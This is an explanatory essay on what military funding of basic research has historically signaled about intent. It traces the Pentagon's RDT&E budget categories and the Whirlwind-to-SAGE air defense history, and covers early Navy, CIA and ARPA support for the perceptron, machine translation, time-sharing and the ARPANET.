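# What Military Funding of Basic AI Research Has Historically Signaled About Strategic Intent

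## What is military funding of basic research, and what could it reveal?

Military funding of basic research is money that armed forces spend on scientific study that isn't aimed at a particular product. In the United States, much of it goes to universities. It has supported computing since the 1940s and artificial intelligence since the field's early years. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) calls the Department of Defense "arguably the first major investor" in AI. Some of that research was used in weapons and command systems, some was used in civilian products, and some was never applied.

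Because the record is so mixed, people disagree about what military funding signals. If a defense ministry pays a professor to study how machines recognize objects, one observer may conclude that the ministry is planning a weapon, and another that it is monitoring a promising field. The grant alone rarely shows which observer is right. What happens to the research afterward, and who pays for that, is usually better evidence.

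### From a grant to a purchased system

The Department of Defense (also called the Pentagon and, since September 2025, the Department of War) divides its research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E) budget by type of work, into categories numbered 6.1 to 6.8. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* (2022), a guide for congressional staff, gives the official definitions.

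A professor of computer vision wins a grant to study how a machine can recognize an object that is mostly hidden. This is basic research (category 6.1), which is done to gain knowledge "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind", though in fields that bear on long-term national security. The professor works with photographs of cups and bicycles, publishes the method and the code, and supervises two students through their doctorates.

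An Army laboratory reads the paper. Army pilots have trouble spotting trucks under trees, and solving that problem is a recognized military need, so the laboratory can use applied research money (6.2). It retrains the algorithm on aerial pictures and measures how often the algorithm finds the truck. The laboratory wants to know whether the idea could work at all, and nobody is building a device yet.

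Next, engineers load the algorithm onto a small drone and fly it over a test range. This is advanced technology development (6.3), the category for prototypes and field experiments. Under the official definition, a 6.3 project is supposed to prove feasibility, and such projects "do not necessarily lead to subsequent development or procurement phases". Even if the drone flies well, the Army can decide that it has better uses for its money. The Pentagon calls categories 6.1 to 6.3 its science and technology budget. In fiscal 2026 the Army had a separate line for AI and machine learning in each of the three, according to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the annual list of research programs that accompanies the President's budget.

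In category 6.4, advanced component development and prototypes, the work becomes specific to a system. The Army tries the algorithm on a particular drone in realistic conditions, with dust on the lens and a poor radio link. In 6.5, system development and demonstration, a contractor engineers the product to meet formal requirements and tests versions that match what the factory will produce. Then the Army buys the drones, normally with procurement money from outside the research budget. Category 6.7, operational system development, pays for upgrades to equipment already in the field or approved for full production. One such upgrade would be teaching the algorithm to recognize a new model of truck. Category 6.7 accounted for more than a third of RDT&E spending in fiscal 2025, while basic research accounted for about 2 percent.

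Two categories fall outside this sequence. Management support (6.6) pays for test ranges, laboratories and the like. Category 6.8, which the Pentagon added in its fiscal 2021 request, covers a set of software pilot programs in which a single budget line can pay for development, testing, purchase and operation. An AI algorithm funded through 6.8 could therefore go from first trial to daily use without changing category, so an outsider could learn very little from its budget code about how close it was to the battlefield.

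Research seldom moves this neatly. The Pentagon uses the word *transition* for the handover of a result to a military user, or to a development program that will fund it, and this handover can skip steps. A company might take the professor's published code, build a commercial product, and sell it to the Army years later without any 6.2 or 6.3 money. One of the doctoral students might join a defense contractor and rebuild the method from memory. In both cases the budget would show a grant and a later purchase, but no link between them.

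### Who pays, and on what terms

Four organizations handle most of the Pentagon's basic research money: the Office of Naval Research (ONR), the Army Research Office, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which looks for high-risk projects with large military payoffs. In fiscal 2022 the Navy had about 25 percent of the basic research (6.1) budget, the Army 22, the Air Force 20 and DARPA 19, according to ASBMB's *Opportunities to Engage with DoD Presentation*, a set of Pentagon slides for biochemists. Nearly half of that money went to universities. The Pentagon provides 46 percent of federal funding for university research in computer and information sciences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), so it is quite ordinary for a computer scientist to take defense money.

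A funder's name is not enough to show whether the research it pays for is basic. The Army Research Office runs the Army's outside basic research program, but ONR also funds applied research and advanced technology development, according to UC Davis' guide for applicants, *Department of Defense (DOD)*. DARPA is even harder to classify. Cheney and Van Atta traced nine of the agency's programs to their origins in *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs* and found no standard route. Some began with a military need, some with a director's enthusiasm, and some with researchers who told the agency what had become possible.

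A funder usually starts with a *solicitation*, a public call for proposals on topics it has chosen. For example, in the Office of Naval Research's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program* (2025), the three service offices offered university teams up to about $1.5 million a year for five years. The 22 topics ranged from signaling in fungal networks to materials for hypersonic flight, and several concerned AI, including brain-inspired models for robots and the monitoring of large generative systems. Proposals had to be for basic research. Reviewers judged them first on scientific merit, but also on "potential DoD relevance". According to Newsroom America's *Department of War Awards $150 Million to 20 University Research Teams* (2026), teams submitted 451 short papers, the offices considered 74 full proposals, and 20 teams won awards totaling $150 million.

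Those awards are grants, which differ legally from development contracts. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Selecting the Appropriate Instrument*, an official may use a grant only after judging that its main purpose is to support a public purpose rather than to acquire something for the government's own use. The recipient may not take a profit. Development projects nearly always use contracts because the government is buying a specific item, such as a prototype. In the invented example, the drone contractor must deliver working software to the Army, while the professor must make an honest effort and report regularly to the Navy, and a finding that the method fails counts as a result.

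The secrecy terms also differ. The Pentagon promises, with narrow exceptions, not to restrict the conduct or publication of unclassified research it funds under 6.1, or under 6.2 when the work is done on a university campus. Applied research done elsewhere, and anything in 6.3 or 6.4, lacks that protection and may have to pass a Pentagon review before publication. Outsiders who cannot judge the science can often still see when a contract replaces a grant, when a deliverable replaces a report, or when a group stops publishing.

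### Four reasons to pay

Sometimes the sponsor has a *planned weapon* in mind and pays for the knowledge needed to build it. Cheney and Van Atta's clearest case is Have Blue, the DARPA program behind the first stealth aircraft. By the early 1970s Soviet air defenses had become good enough to keep American bombers out, and Pentagon officials wanted a combat plane that radar could hardly detect. DARPA paid aircraft companies for studies, then paid Lockheed to build a small demonstrator, which flew in 1977. The Air Force received its first F-117A in 1981. Have Blue was never basic research, but it illustrates the motive because officials started with a military need and worked back to the engineering.

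With *insurance* against surprise, by contrast, the sponsor does not know which field will matter, so it puts a little money into many. In the 2025 solicitation, the service offices wrote that the Pentagon invests broadly so that it has "early cognizance of new scientific knowledge". The topic list supports this, since it includes research on fungi that was probably not chosen with a weapon in mind.

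A sponsor may also care less about the results than about training experts whom the armed services can later hire or consult. Widder and colleagues, who argue that the label "basic" obscures military purposes, cite the 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, a Pentagon program for open-ended research. Its stated aims include training students "for the defense workforce". The three service offices also support a fellowship for doctoral students, according to NDSEG's *DoD Supporting Agencies*.

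A government may also fund basic research because a rival is funding it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists the research spending of adversaries, potential adversaries and allies among the factors that influence Congress when it sets the defense research budget. If the rival responds in the same way, each side's spending can lead the other to spend more.

The professor's vision grant is consistent with every one of these motives. An Army planner may want the truck-finding drone, a program officer at ONR may want to know where computer vision is going, a personnel official may want two new doctors of computer science, and a member of Congress may have voted for the money after a briefing on Chinese research. Officials also give several reasons at once. When the Department of Defense announced $43 million for university laboratory equipment in 2025, it cited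 both the nation's technological advantage and its future scientific workforce. At this stage, all the motives are reasons to pay a good scientist to do open research, so the grant doesn't reveal which of them led to it.

Different motives for funding basic research lead to different spending later. A sponsor with a planned weapon will move a good result into 6.4 (prototype development) and find a military user for it. A sponsor that wanted insurance can stop once it understands the field. Funding for training should continue even when the results disappoint, provided that students keep graduating, and funding meant to counter a rival should rise and fall with the rival's apparent activity.

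### Intent, signals and likelihood ratios

Only the first of these motives amounts to *strategic intent*, which here means a government's settled aim to obtain and use a military capability. Curiosity, insurance and keeping up with a field do not count, although any of them can develop into intent later. *Militarization* is the point at which research becomes a system that armed forces buy, deploy or use in operations. Either can occur without the other, since a government can want a weapon and fail to build it, and an army can adopt a technology that nobody had military plans for when the research began.

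A *signal* is anything outsiders can observe that should change their estimate of a government's intent, whether or not the government meant it to be noticed. Its strength depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as often the signal appears when the intent is present as when it is absent. A signal with a ratio near 1 is almost worthless as evidence, even if it looks alarming.

In an invented example, a government wants a weapon from 20 of 100 fields of research. It gives university grants in 18 of those 20 and, for the other reasons, in 48 of the remaining 80. In a smaller number of fields, an armed service has a budget to develop a specific system.

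| What an outsider sees | Among the 20 fields with intent | Among the 80 without | Likelihood ratio | Chance of intent once seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A university grant | 18 (90%) | 48 (60%) | 1.5 | 18 in 66, or 27% |
| Money to develop a specific system | 10 (50%) | 2 (2.5%) | 20 | 10 in 12, or 83% |

Before seeing any evidence, the outsider should put the chance of intent in any one field at 20 percent. A grant raises that only to 27 percent, while development money raises it to 83 percent. These figures come from multiplying the starting odds by the likelihood ratio. For development money the ratio is 20, so odds of 1 to 4 become 5 to 1. The result depends heavily on the starting odds. If the government wanted a weapon from only one field in 100, the same development money would raise the chance of intent to only about 17 percent.

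A grant applicant's explanation of why the research matters to the armed forces is a weak sign of the sponsor's intent. Regulations require defense research grants to fund work that relates to "weapons systems and other military needs" or is "of potential interest" to the funding agency. Applicants therefore give such an explanation whatever the sponsor intends, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

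Strong signs of intent tend to be *costly signals*, which are actions that a government without the intent would not pay for. A high price alone does not make an action a costly signal. A large supercomputer costs far more than a professor's grant, but a government with no weapon in mind might still want one for weather forecasts. Training crews for a particular aircraft, or cutting an existing program to make room for a new one, makes little sense unless someone plans to use the result.

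Have Blue shows the difference within a single program. In 1976 the Air Force doubted that a stealthy strike plane was worth having, and its leaders agreed to support the project only if the money did not come from existing programs, especially the F-16 fighter. That support cost the service almost nothing and revealed little about what it wanted. After the successful flights of 1977, the Pentagon ordered a wing of 75 aircraft, to be ready in four years, and skipped the usual prototyping stage to get them. That order showed that the Pentagon intended to field the plane. The episode also shows that "the government" may not have a single intent, since civilian officials in the Pentagon wanted the plane well before the Air Force did.

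### Two ways to be wrong

An outsider who reads research funding for signs of intent can see a weapons plan where there is none or miss one that exists, and guarding against the first error makes the second more likely. In the invented example, someone who treats every university grant as evidence of a weapons plan will flag 66 fields and be wrong about 48 of them. Someone who waits for development money will wrongly flag only two fields but miss 10 of the 20 real plans.

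Waiting for development funding is also risky because it comes late, when there may be little time left to respond, and the best evidence may be secret. Only a dozen or so people in the Pentagon's civilian leadership, DARPA and the Air Force knew about Have Blue, and the program to build the F-117A stealth fighter was also secret. An outsider who relied on the published budget could have known about every open research grant without learning about the fighter.

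The harm from each mistake depends on who makes it. A professor who wrongly suspects a weapons plan turns down money for harmless work, and one who misses a real plan may help build something they would have refused to work on. For a rival government, a false alarm can be worse than missing a real plan, because it may start its own weapons program in response to one that never existed.

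## How did a research computer become the SAGE air defense system?

In the 1950s the US Air Force built the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), a network of computers that tracked aircraft by radar and guided fighters toward them. SAGE grew out of Whirlwind, a computer that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed for a different purpose under a 1944 Navy contract. Whirlwind is the clearest early case of computing research that became a strategic system. But it is hard to infer strategic intent from its budget, because the Navy office that sponsored Whirlwind was cutting its funding just before the Air Force discovered that it needed such a machine.

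### From flight trainer to general computer

Captain Luis de Florez, who ran the Navy's work on training devices, wanted a single flight trainer that could imitate any warplane, so that the Navy would not have to build one for each model. MIT's aeronautical engineers wanted it so that pilots could try out designs that existed only as wind-tunnel data. In December 1944 the Navy agreed to pay about $75,000 for a preliminary study, according to *Project Whirlwind* (Redmond and Smith, 1975), the standard history of the machine. A skeptical Navy captain called the proposal "essentially a physicist's dream and an engineer's nightmare."

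The trainer had to solve the equations of flight fast enough for the cockpit to respond as the pilot moved the controls. This is *real-time* computing, in which a correct answer is useless if it comes late. Jay Forrester, the young engineer in charge, first planned an analog machine, which represents a quantity such as airspeed by a voltage or the turning of a shaft. In the autumn of 1945 he learned that the University of Pennsylvania was designing digital computers, which work with numbers, and he switched to a digital design. A digital machine could solve many kinds of problems besides flight. Forrester and his deputy, Robert Everett, became more interested in the computer than in the cockpit, and MIT never built the trainer.

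The Navy was now paying for a very fast general-purpose computer that had no settled use. In 1947 its engineers wrote two papers on how a computer could direct antisubmarine warfare, and MIT's *Forecast for Military Systems Using Electronic Digital Computers* (1948) set out more military uses during a funding dispute. These papers came from researchers who needed funds, though an outsider might have taken them for Navy plans. They failed to persuade the officials who controlled the budget.

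### The Navy loses patience

Those officials worked for the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which Congress had created in 1946. ONR took over Whirlwind in stages between September 1948 and February 1949. Its Mathematics Branch, under Mina Rees, saw computers mainly as tools for scientific calculation, and Whirlwind looked far too expensive for that purpose. The mathematician John von Neumann was building a computer at Princeton for about $650,000. Whirlwind eventually cost about $5 million, partly because Forrester insisted on a reliable prototype that manufacturers could copy, while von Neumann's group was content with an experimental machine.

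MIT's estimates also kept rising. In the spring of 1947 the engineers and their Navy supervisors expected to need about $500,000 for fiscal 1949, which ran from July 1948 to June 1949. By December 1947 the estimate was $1.2 million. In August 1948 MIT asked for $1.83 million to cover fifteen months, nearly as much as ONR planned to spend on all mathematical research. ONR offered $900,000, and added $300,000 after MIT's leaders defended the project. It then cut the next year's allocation to $750,000. For fiscal 1951 Forrester asked for $1.15 million, but in January 1950 the head of ONR's computer branch told him to expect $250,000 to $300,000.

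By then the project had a more dangerous critic in the Research and Development Board, which coordinated research across the armed services. The board had appointed three engineers and scientists from industry to review the Pentagon's computer projects. Finishing Whirlwind, one of thirteen machines they counted, would take about 27 percent of the program's total cost. In December 1949 they reported that Whirlwind lacked a "suitable end use" and that the Navy should stop paying for its completion unless a use could be found. They also complained that too little military computer research dealt with real-time computing, which was Whirlwind's purpose. The three specialists had visited the laboratory and still did not connect the two points, so an outsider who saw only the budget probably would not have either.

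### The Air Force finds a use

The Air Force was already worried about bombers. In December 1947 its vice chief of staff, General Hoyt Vandenberg, wrote to the Research and Development Board that the country lacked an adequate air defense, and in March 1948 the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the Air Force primary responsibility for providing one. On August 29, 1949, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, about three years earlier than American experts expected. President Truman announced the test on September 23.

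George Valley, an MIT physicist on the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board, visited a radar station and found equipment left over from the Second World War and operators with very little training in air defense. On November 8 he wrote to the board's chairman about the problem, and by mid-December the Air Force had formed the Air Defense Systems Engineering Committee, usually called the Valley committee after its chair.

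The committee recognized that radar cannot detect aircraft below the horizon, so a bomber flying low could pass between widely spaced stations. Many small radars set close together would fill the gaps but produce far more reports than people could plot by hand. Only a computer could combine the reports quickly enough. When Valley telephoned computer manufacturers asking for one, they dismissed him as a crackpot, according to the history published by MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

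A colleague then told Valley that a suitable machine was under construction on his own campus and that its sponsor was about to abandon it. Valley had lunch with Forrester on January 27, 1950, two weeks after ONR had named its reduced figure. On the morning of March 6, ONR and MIT officials agreed to limit Whirlwind's Navy funding to $250,000 for the coming year. That afternoon, Valley told them that the Air Force would probably pay about $500,000 for air defense experiments.

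The transition from ONR to Air Force funding was not planned. ONR had been trying to cut the project since 1948, and it named its lowest funding figure before Valley had spoken to Forrester. Redmond and Smith conclude that the cut did not depend on the Air Force's offer.

In September 1950 the committee tested its idea at Hanscom Field, near Boston. An aircraft flew past an old radar, and a device at the site sent the radar's signal over a telephone line to Whirlwind, which displayed the result on its screen. The next month the committee compared the existing air defenses to an animal that was "lame, purblind, and idiot-like". It said the idiocy was the worst of these faults, because there was little sense in buying better fighters and missiles if the system could not direct them intelligently.

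Vandenberg, by now chief of staff, asked MIT in December to set up a laboratory for air defense. MIT's president, James Killian, was reluctant to take on another large military project and asked for a study first. The study group of 28 scientists, 11 of them from MIT, endorsed a centralized system built around a digital computer. MIT founded the laboratory in 1951 as Project Lincoln, later renamed Lincoln Laboratory. Killian wanted it off campus because he thought secret research conflicted with a university's duty to share its results. The Air Force's chief scientist had expected a staff of about 100 and a budget of $2 million a year. Within about two years the laboratory employed 1,800 people, and during the 1950s it spent more than $20 million a year.

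Whirlwind's engineers became the laboratory's computer division. A June 1952 budget memo, *Condensed Summary of FY54* (Forrester and Everett, 1952), listed two main objectives. One was the Cape Cod System, "a model of a complete air defense system" with Whirlwind at its center. Testing began in September 1953 with simulated data. Later the Air Force used its own bombers to simulate Soviet ones and sent fighters from four bases to intercept them.

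Even then, some commanders distrusted the scheme, and until 1953 the Air Force also paid the University of Michigan to develop a rival system. *The Air Force Goes Digital* (Rozee, 2015), a thesis on how MIT won the argument, opens with Valley's remark that anyone who thought SAGE was accepted "because of its excellence alone" was gullible.

### How SAGE guided a fighter

A radar measures an aircraft's direction from where the antenna is pointing, and its distance from the time an echo takes to return. At each SAGE radar station, equipment turned these measurements into digital messages and sent them over telephone lines to a direction center, a four-story concrete blockhouse containing an IBM computer called the AN/FSQ-7.

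The computer placed the reports from all its radars on one map and linked successive reports of the same aircraft into a track. Suppose a radar detects an aircraft, and 12 seconds later detects it 1.6 miles farther east. The aircraft is flying east at 8 miles a minute, or 480 miles an hour, so the computer can predict where the next report should appear.

Operators watched the tracks on screens. An operator could use a light gun, a pointing device shaped like a pistol, to select an aircraft, request more information about it from the computer and give it an identification number. Another radar measured its height. If the officers in charge judged the aircraft hostile, they assigned a fighter or a missile to it. The system was "semi-automatic" because people still made these decisions.

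The computer then worked out where the fighter could meet the bomber. Suppose the bomber is 90 miles due north of the fighter and flying east at 8 miles a minute, and the fighter can fly at 10. To stay due south of the bomber as it closes in, the fighter must also move east at 8 miles a minute. By Pythagoras's theorem, that leaves √(10² − 8²) = 6 miles a minute for flying north. The fighter closes the gap in 15 minutes on a heading about 53 degrees east of north, and the two aircraft meet 120 miles east of the bomber's starting position.

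The direction center radioed the course to the pilot or, in some later fighters, sent it straight to the autopilot. If the bomber turned, the computer updated its track from new radar reports and recalculated the fighter's course. After a two-minute delay, the bomber would have been 16 miles from the position the computer had for it, so the Air Force needed a machine built for real-time work.

### What the Air Force got for its money

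The first SAGE direction center opened in 1958 at McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey, according to ETHW's *Milestone-Proposal:SAGE (Semi Automatic Ground Environment)*, an engineering landmark nomination. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* says the finished network linked 23 sites in the United States and Canada. The network became fully operational in 1963 and ran into the 1980s.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *The SAGE Air Defense System* puts SAGE's cost above that of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Commonly cited totals run from $8 billion to $12 billion in 1964 dollars, and probably vary with how many of the radars, aircraft and missiles each estimate includes.

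SAGE probably would not have stopped a Soviet attack. Bombers could have jammed its radars, and its blockhouses could withstand only about 5 pounds per square inch above normal air pressure, so a nearby nuclear explosion would have destroyed them. By 1963, the main threat came from ballistic missiles, which no fighter could intercept. These limits do not weaken SAGE as evidence of intent, because the Air Force still bought the system, staffed it and kept it running for more than two decades.

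### What the funding showed, year by year

| Period | Who paid for the work at MIT | Stated purpose | Evidence of a plan for computerized air defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1944 | Navy, about $75,000 | Study of a flight trainer | None |
| 1945 to mid-1948 | Navy, $1.8 million committed | Trainer, then a general digital computer | None |
| Fiscal 1949 | ONR, $1.2 million | Completing the computer | None |
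| Fiscal 1950 | ONR, $750,000; Air Force, about $122,000 from March 1949 | Completing the computer; study of air traffic control | Weak |
| Fiscal 1951 | ONR, $280,000; Air Force, about $500,000 | Scientific and naval uses; air defense experiments | Moderate |
| From 1951, at Lincoln Laboratory | Mainly the Air Force, rising to more than $20 million a year | Developing an air defense system | Strong |

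Until 1951 the size of Whirlwind's budget was a poor guide to military intent. The project received more money in fiscal 1949, when it had no military job, than in fiscal 1951, when it had one. A better clue was that the money now came from the Air Force, which was responsible for air defense, and was for air defense experiments. Even so, $500,000 was a small amount to spend to test an idea, and the Air Force might have spent it as insurance.

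The new laboratory had its own buildings and more than a thousand people working on air defense. It was a costly signal, and much better evidence of strategic intent. An observer who waited for the laboratory to appear would still have had about seven years' notice before the first center opened.

Seeing the earlier signs would have taken some luck, and the Soviet test was a better public clue than anything in the contract. The project's report for the first quarter of 1950 (MIT Servomechanisms Laboratory, 1950) named ONR as the sponsor and listed applications such as mathematics, science, engineering and simulation. An earlier report from the laboratory was marked Confidential. The Air Force also sent its money through the Navy's existing research contract. The Air Force transferred $480,000 to ONR in November 1950, and the following June *Proposal for Expenditure of $50,000 on Contract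 N5ori-60, Task Order 1* (Fahnestock and Forester, 1951) set out plans for another such sum. On paper, a Navy research contract was simply continuing.

Anyone who took ONR's cuts to Whirlwind's funding as a sign of fading military interest would have been misled. The cuts weren't a sign of growing interest either, since ONR made them because the project was expensive and knew of no weapon on the way. One service's research budget therefore gave very little evidence of what another service would soon want.

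Whose intent the funding should have revealed is also unclear. In a statement on the Computer History Museum's *Paul Edwards* page, the historian Paul Edwards, author of *The Closed World*, a study of computing and Cold War politics, traces SAGE to academic scientists and engineers rather than to "military imperatives". That is fair to Valley and Forrester, who supplied the design and the machine, but Vandenberg was asking for better air defenses nearly two years before Valley wrote his letter. The Air Force wanted air defense before it had a computer for it, while ONR had the computer but did not have air defense in mind. Rees later said that Forrester's group was "lucky" in how it found its new sponsor.

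## What did the armed services want from the first AI research?

The Air Force's only goal for SAGE was a working defense against bombers, but it is harder to say what the sponsors of the first AI research wanted. Between the early 1950s and 1969, the armed services, the CIA and ARPA (DARPA's name until 1972) paid for a machine that learned to recognize shapes, programs that translated Russian, and university laboratories that tried to make computers reason.

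According to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of federal support for computing, the idea of AI came from the private sector, but the field's growth depended largely on public money, most of it from DARPA and other parts of the Pentagon. The sums were small by military standards. In 1950 the government was spending $15 million to $20 million a year on all computing, which remained a minor expense beside missiles and aircraft for the rest of the decade. A service could fund AI without giving up anything it cared about, so the spending was not a costly signal.

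### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, wanted to know how a brain learns to recognize what it sees. He proposed the *perceptron*, a network of simplified nerve cells that could learn from examples. It was an ancestor of today's neural networks. The laboratory had run the project internally for more than a year before ONR began to support it in July 1957 (Rosenblatt, 1958). In his proposal from the spring of 1957, Rosenblatt predicted that such machines would eventually form concepts, translate languages and collate military intelligence. Dobson and Mosteirin (2025) put ONR's spending at $40,000 in 1958, with $100,000 planned for 1959.

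The Mark I, which Rosenblatt later built, took in a picture through a square of 400 light sensors. Wires ran at random from the sensors to a layer of association units, and each unit switched on if enough of its sensors were active. In simplified form, every active unit then added its own *weight*, a positive or negative number, to a total. If the total was above zero, the output was "ship". Otherwise it was "no ship". If a picture of a ship switches on three units with weights of 2, −3 and −1, the total is −2 and the output is wrong. The correction raises each of those weights by 1, to 3, −2 and 0. The total is now 1, so the output is right. After many such corrections, the machine can often identify ships that were not in the earlier pictures.

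ONR showed the perceptron to reporters in July 1958, before the Mark I existed. A program on a Weather Bureau computer learned from 30 or 40 examples to tell cards with a square on the left from cards with a square on the right, and then got 97 percent of its trials right. The *New York Times* reported predictions that later perceptrons would recognize people and instantly translate speech, and the *Daily Boston Globe* wrote that such devices might be important to "the defense of the Western World". Dobson and Mosteirin fault a reporter for writing that the machine needed no human training, but Rosenblatt made the same claim about a version he had not yet built, in the laboratory's magazine that summer. He also warned there that "we cannot expect practical applications in the immediate future". Marshall Yovits, his sponsor at ONR, disliked the talk of mechanical brains. The publicity is poor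 evidence of what the Navy meant to do with the machine, because the laboratory and ONR both had budgets to defend in the first year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik.

ONR's next contract is better evidence. Under it, engineers at the laboratory tested the Mark I on photo interpretation, which meant finding ships, aircraft and buildings in aerial photographs. The sensors registered only black and white, which turned an aerial photograph into a jumble of spots, so the engineers traced objects from photographs, filled in the outlines and projected the silhouettes. Murray (1961), in *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation*, reported that the machine detected a ship against a cluttered background in 20 of 24 tests and falsely detected one in 3 of 24. It also recognized aircraft in protective bays in 11 of 12 tests. Murray noted in a footnote that "target" was "not intended as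 a military term".

Suppose an analyst has 10,000 photographs, 100 of which show a ship. A machine with the same error rates would give the analyst about 83 of the photographs with ships and about 1,240 without. The analyst would have about 1,320 photographs to examine instead of 10,000, but would never see the other 17 ships.

The CIA was interested in automating the interpretation of reconnaissance photographs. *Sensing the Threat* (2026), a report by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, calls this ambition "as old as overhead reconnaissance itself". O'Connor (2022), in *Undercover Algorithm*, used declassified papers to show that the CIA-run National Photographic Interpretation Center worked on the perceptron from 1963 to 1966. The center wanted a machine to deal with the many pictures in which nothing had changed, so that people could concentrate on the rest. Its director,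 Arthur Lundahl, estimated that his staff had worked 200,000 hours of overtime in a single building, and new satellites were about to send back far more film.

The CIA's internal memo *Report on Perceptron* (1963) described the work as fundamental research that was "likely to be slow in yielding directly applicable techniques or hardware". It recommended supporting the research anyway, and noted that the effort would otherwise end in June because the Navy could no longer fund it. In January 1966 the center signed a new contract for automatic target recognition that left out the perceptron.

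ONR continued to fund Rosenblatt's research at Cornell University until 1971. The Navy had dropped the work closest to military use and kept the brain research. Lack of money may partly explain this, but a sponsor planning a weapon would probably have done the opposite. It seems more likely that the Navy funded the perceptron as insurance or as scientific patronage. The CIA, by contrast, had a specific use for it and found that it didn't work well enough.

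The Navy and the CIA had already dropped the photo work when *Perceptrons* was published in 1969. Many histories blame the perceptron's decline on this book, in which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that simple versions of the network cannot learn certain tasks. The book may well have discouraged later sponsors.

### Machine translation

The sponsors of machine translation wanted to read Russian. In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that turned Russian sentences into English using 250 words and six rules of grammar. It looked up each word in its dictionary, where codes determined which English equivalent it picked and whether it changed the word order. The organizers had chosen sentences that suited the rules, and ordinary Russian proved much harder to translate.

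Federal agencies spent $19.8 million on machine translation research between 1953 and 1965, according to *Government Support of Machine-Translation Research*, an appendix to a 1966 National Academies report. The Pentagon provided $11.9 million, including $9.6 million from the Air Force. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian agency for basic science, provided $6.6 million and the CIA $1.3 million.

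Some of the intelligence money is not identified as such in those totals. Georgetown received $411,600 in NSF grants between 1956 and 1958, but $305,000 of that was money the CIA had transferred to the NSF. The Air Force also funded a research group in Cambridge, England, through the NSF. Because these grants carried the NSF's name, they would have looked like funding for civilian science.

In April 1964 the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee at the NSF director's request. Its report, ALPAC (1966), advised the Pentagon, the CIA and the NSF, which by then had a joint group to coordinate their projects (Hutchins 1996). The committee found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and that the government had no shortage of translators. It saw little prospect of useful machine translation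 soon, and instead recommended research on language and on tools to help human translators. Most of the funding for machine translation ended over the next few years.

ALPAC judged machine translation research as one would judge a product, by what the translations cost and whether readers could use them. ONR does not seem to have held Rosenblatt's brain model to any such standard. This difference is better evidence of what each sponsor wanted than the amount each spent.

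The report only partly explains the decline. Air Force spending had already fallen from $1.5 million in fiscal 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, then jumped to just over $2 million in 1964 and dropped to $680,000 in 1965. The appendix leaves out the cost of running a machine translation center at the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division in Ohio, which was translating Russian documents for intelligence analysts. The Air Force kept using machine translation after the research money dried up, and in 1970 the division installed a newer program, Systran, whose designer had worked on the Georgetown project. Machine translation was already in modest military use before ALPAC reported, and, as with Whirlwind, the cuts did not mean that military interest had faded.

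### Licklider's office

ARPA's computing office began as a military research program in command and control, the means by which commanders gather information and issue orders. The Pentagon gave the agency this program in 1961, along with a large computer left over from the SAGE program. In October 1962 ARPA hired J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had worked on SAGE at MIT, to run the command and control research. Under him it became the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO).

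Licklider believed that commanders and scientists both needed a computer that responded while they were still thinking about the problem. Most users at the time handed in a stack of punched cards and came back hours later for the result. Licklider later recalled arguing that nobody could direct a battle that way. He therefore used command-and-control money to develop *time-sharing*, in which one computer switches rapidly among many users. If 30 people are connected and each gets a tenth of a second in turn, nobody waits more than three seconds for a turn.

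IPTO's budget was roughly $10 million a year. MIT received about $2 million in 1963 to start Project MAC, which combined time-sharing with Minsky's AI group. John McCarthy's AI laboratory at Stanford and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's group at Carnegie also got long-term support. Technology's Stories, a history magazine, calls ARPA the primary funder of AI research through the field's first two booms.

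In an April 1963 memo to these researchers, Licklider hoped that they would produce the technology the military needed by pursuing their own interests. If a military problem never came up in their research, he wrote, ARPA could deal with it separately. The memo is good evidence of intent because Licklider was writing to people he already funded, so he had little reason to exaggerate the science or its military value.

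Project titles are less reliable evidence of what the services wanted. *DARPA's Impact on AI* (Brachman, Gunning and Burke, 2020) describes Shakey, a robot that ARPA funded at the Stanford Research Institute, as an attempt to combine perception, reasoning and action in one machine. The institute titled its reports to the project's sponsors *Application of Intelligent Automata to Reconnaissance*. Shakey and similar robots moved boxes and went through doorways, and no army could have used Shakey for reconnaissance. By 1969 the AI laboratories had produced little that a soldier could use. Time-sharing was more successful, but the armed forces, like everyone else, got it largely through commercial computers.

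### The ARPANET and nuclear war

The officials who started the ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew, said they wanted to connect the computers at ARPA's research laboratories. In 1966 Robert Taylor, then IPTO's director, had three terminals in his office, each connected to a different time-sharing computer, and had to change seats to switch between them. He asked ARPA's director, Charles Herzfeld, for money to link the laboratories' machines and got about $1 million. This account differs from the popular story that ARPA built the network so that military communications would survive a nuclear attack.

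In the June 1968 program plan for the ARPANET, Lawrence Roberts gave two aims: to learn how to connect computers of different kinds, and to make research more productive by letting laboratories share machines and programs. He added that the military would need the same techniques. The first four sites, three universities and the Stanford Research Institute, went online in late 1969. Herzfeld later rejected the claim that the network was built to survive a nuclear attack. He wrote that the military did need a command system that could survive one, but that building it wasn't ARPA's job.

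The story probably comes from a different project. In the early 1960s Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, designed a network for the Air Force that would keep working after an attack had destroyed many of its links. The network would cut each message into small blocks and send each block along whatever route was still open. The Air Force never built it. Roberts learned of Baran's work in 1967, and the ARPANET moved data in a similar way, which also lets computers share a telephone line efficiently.

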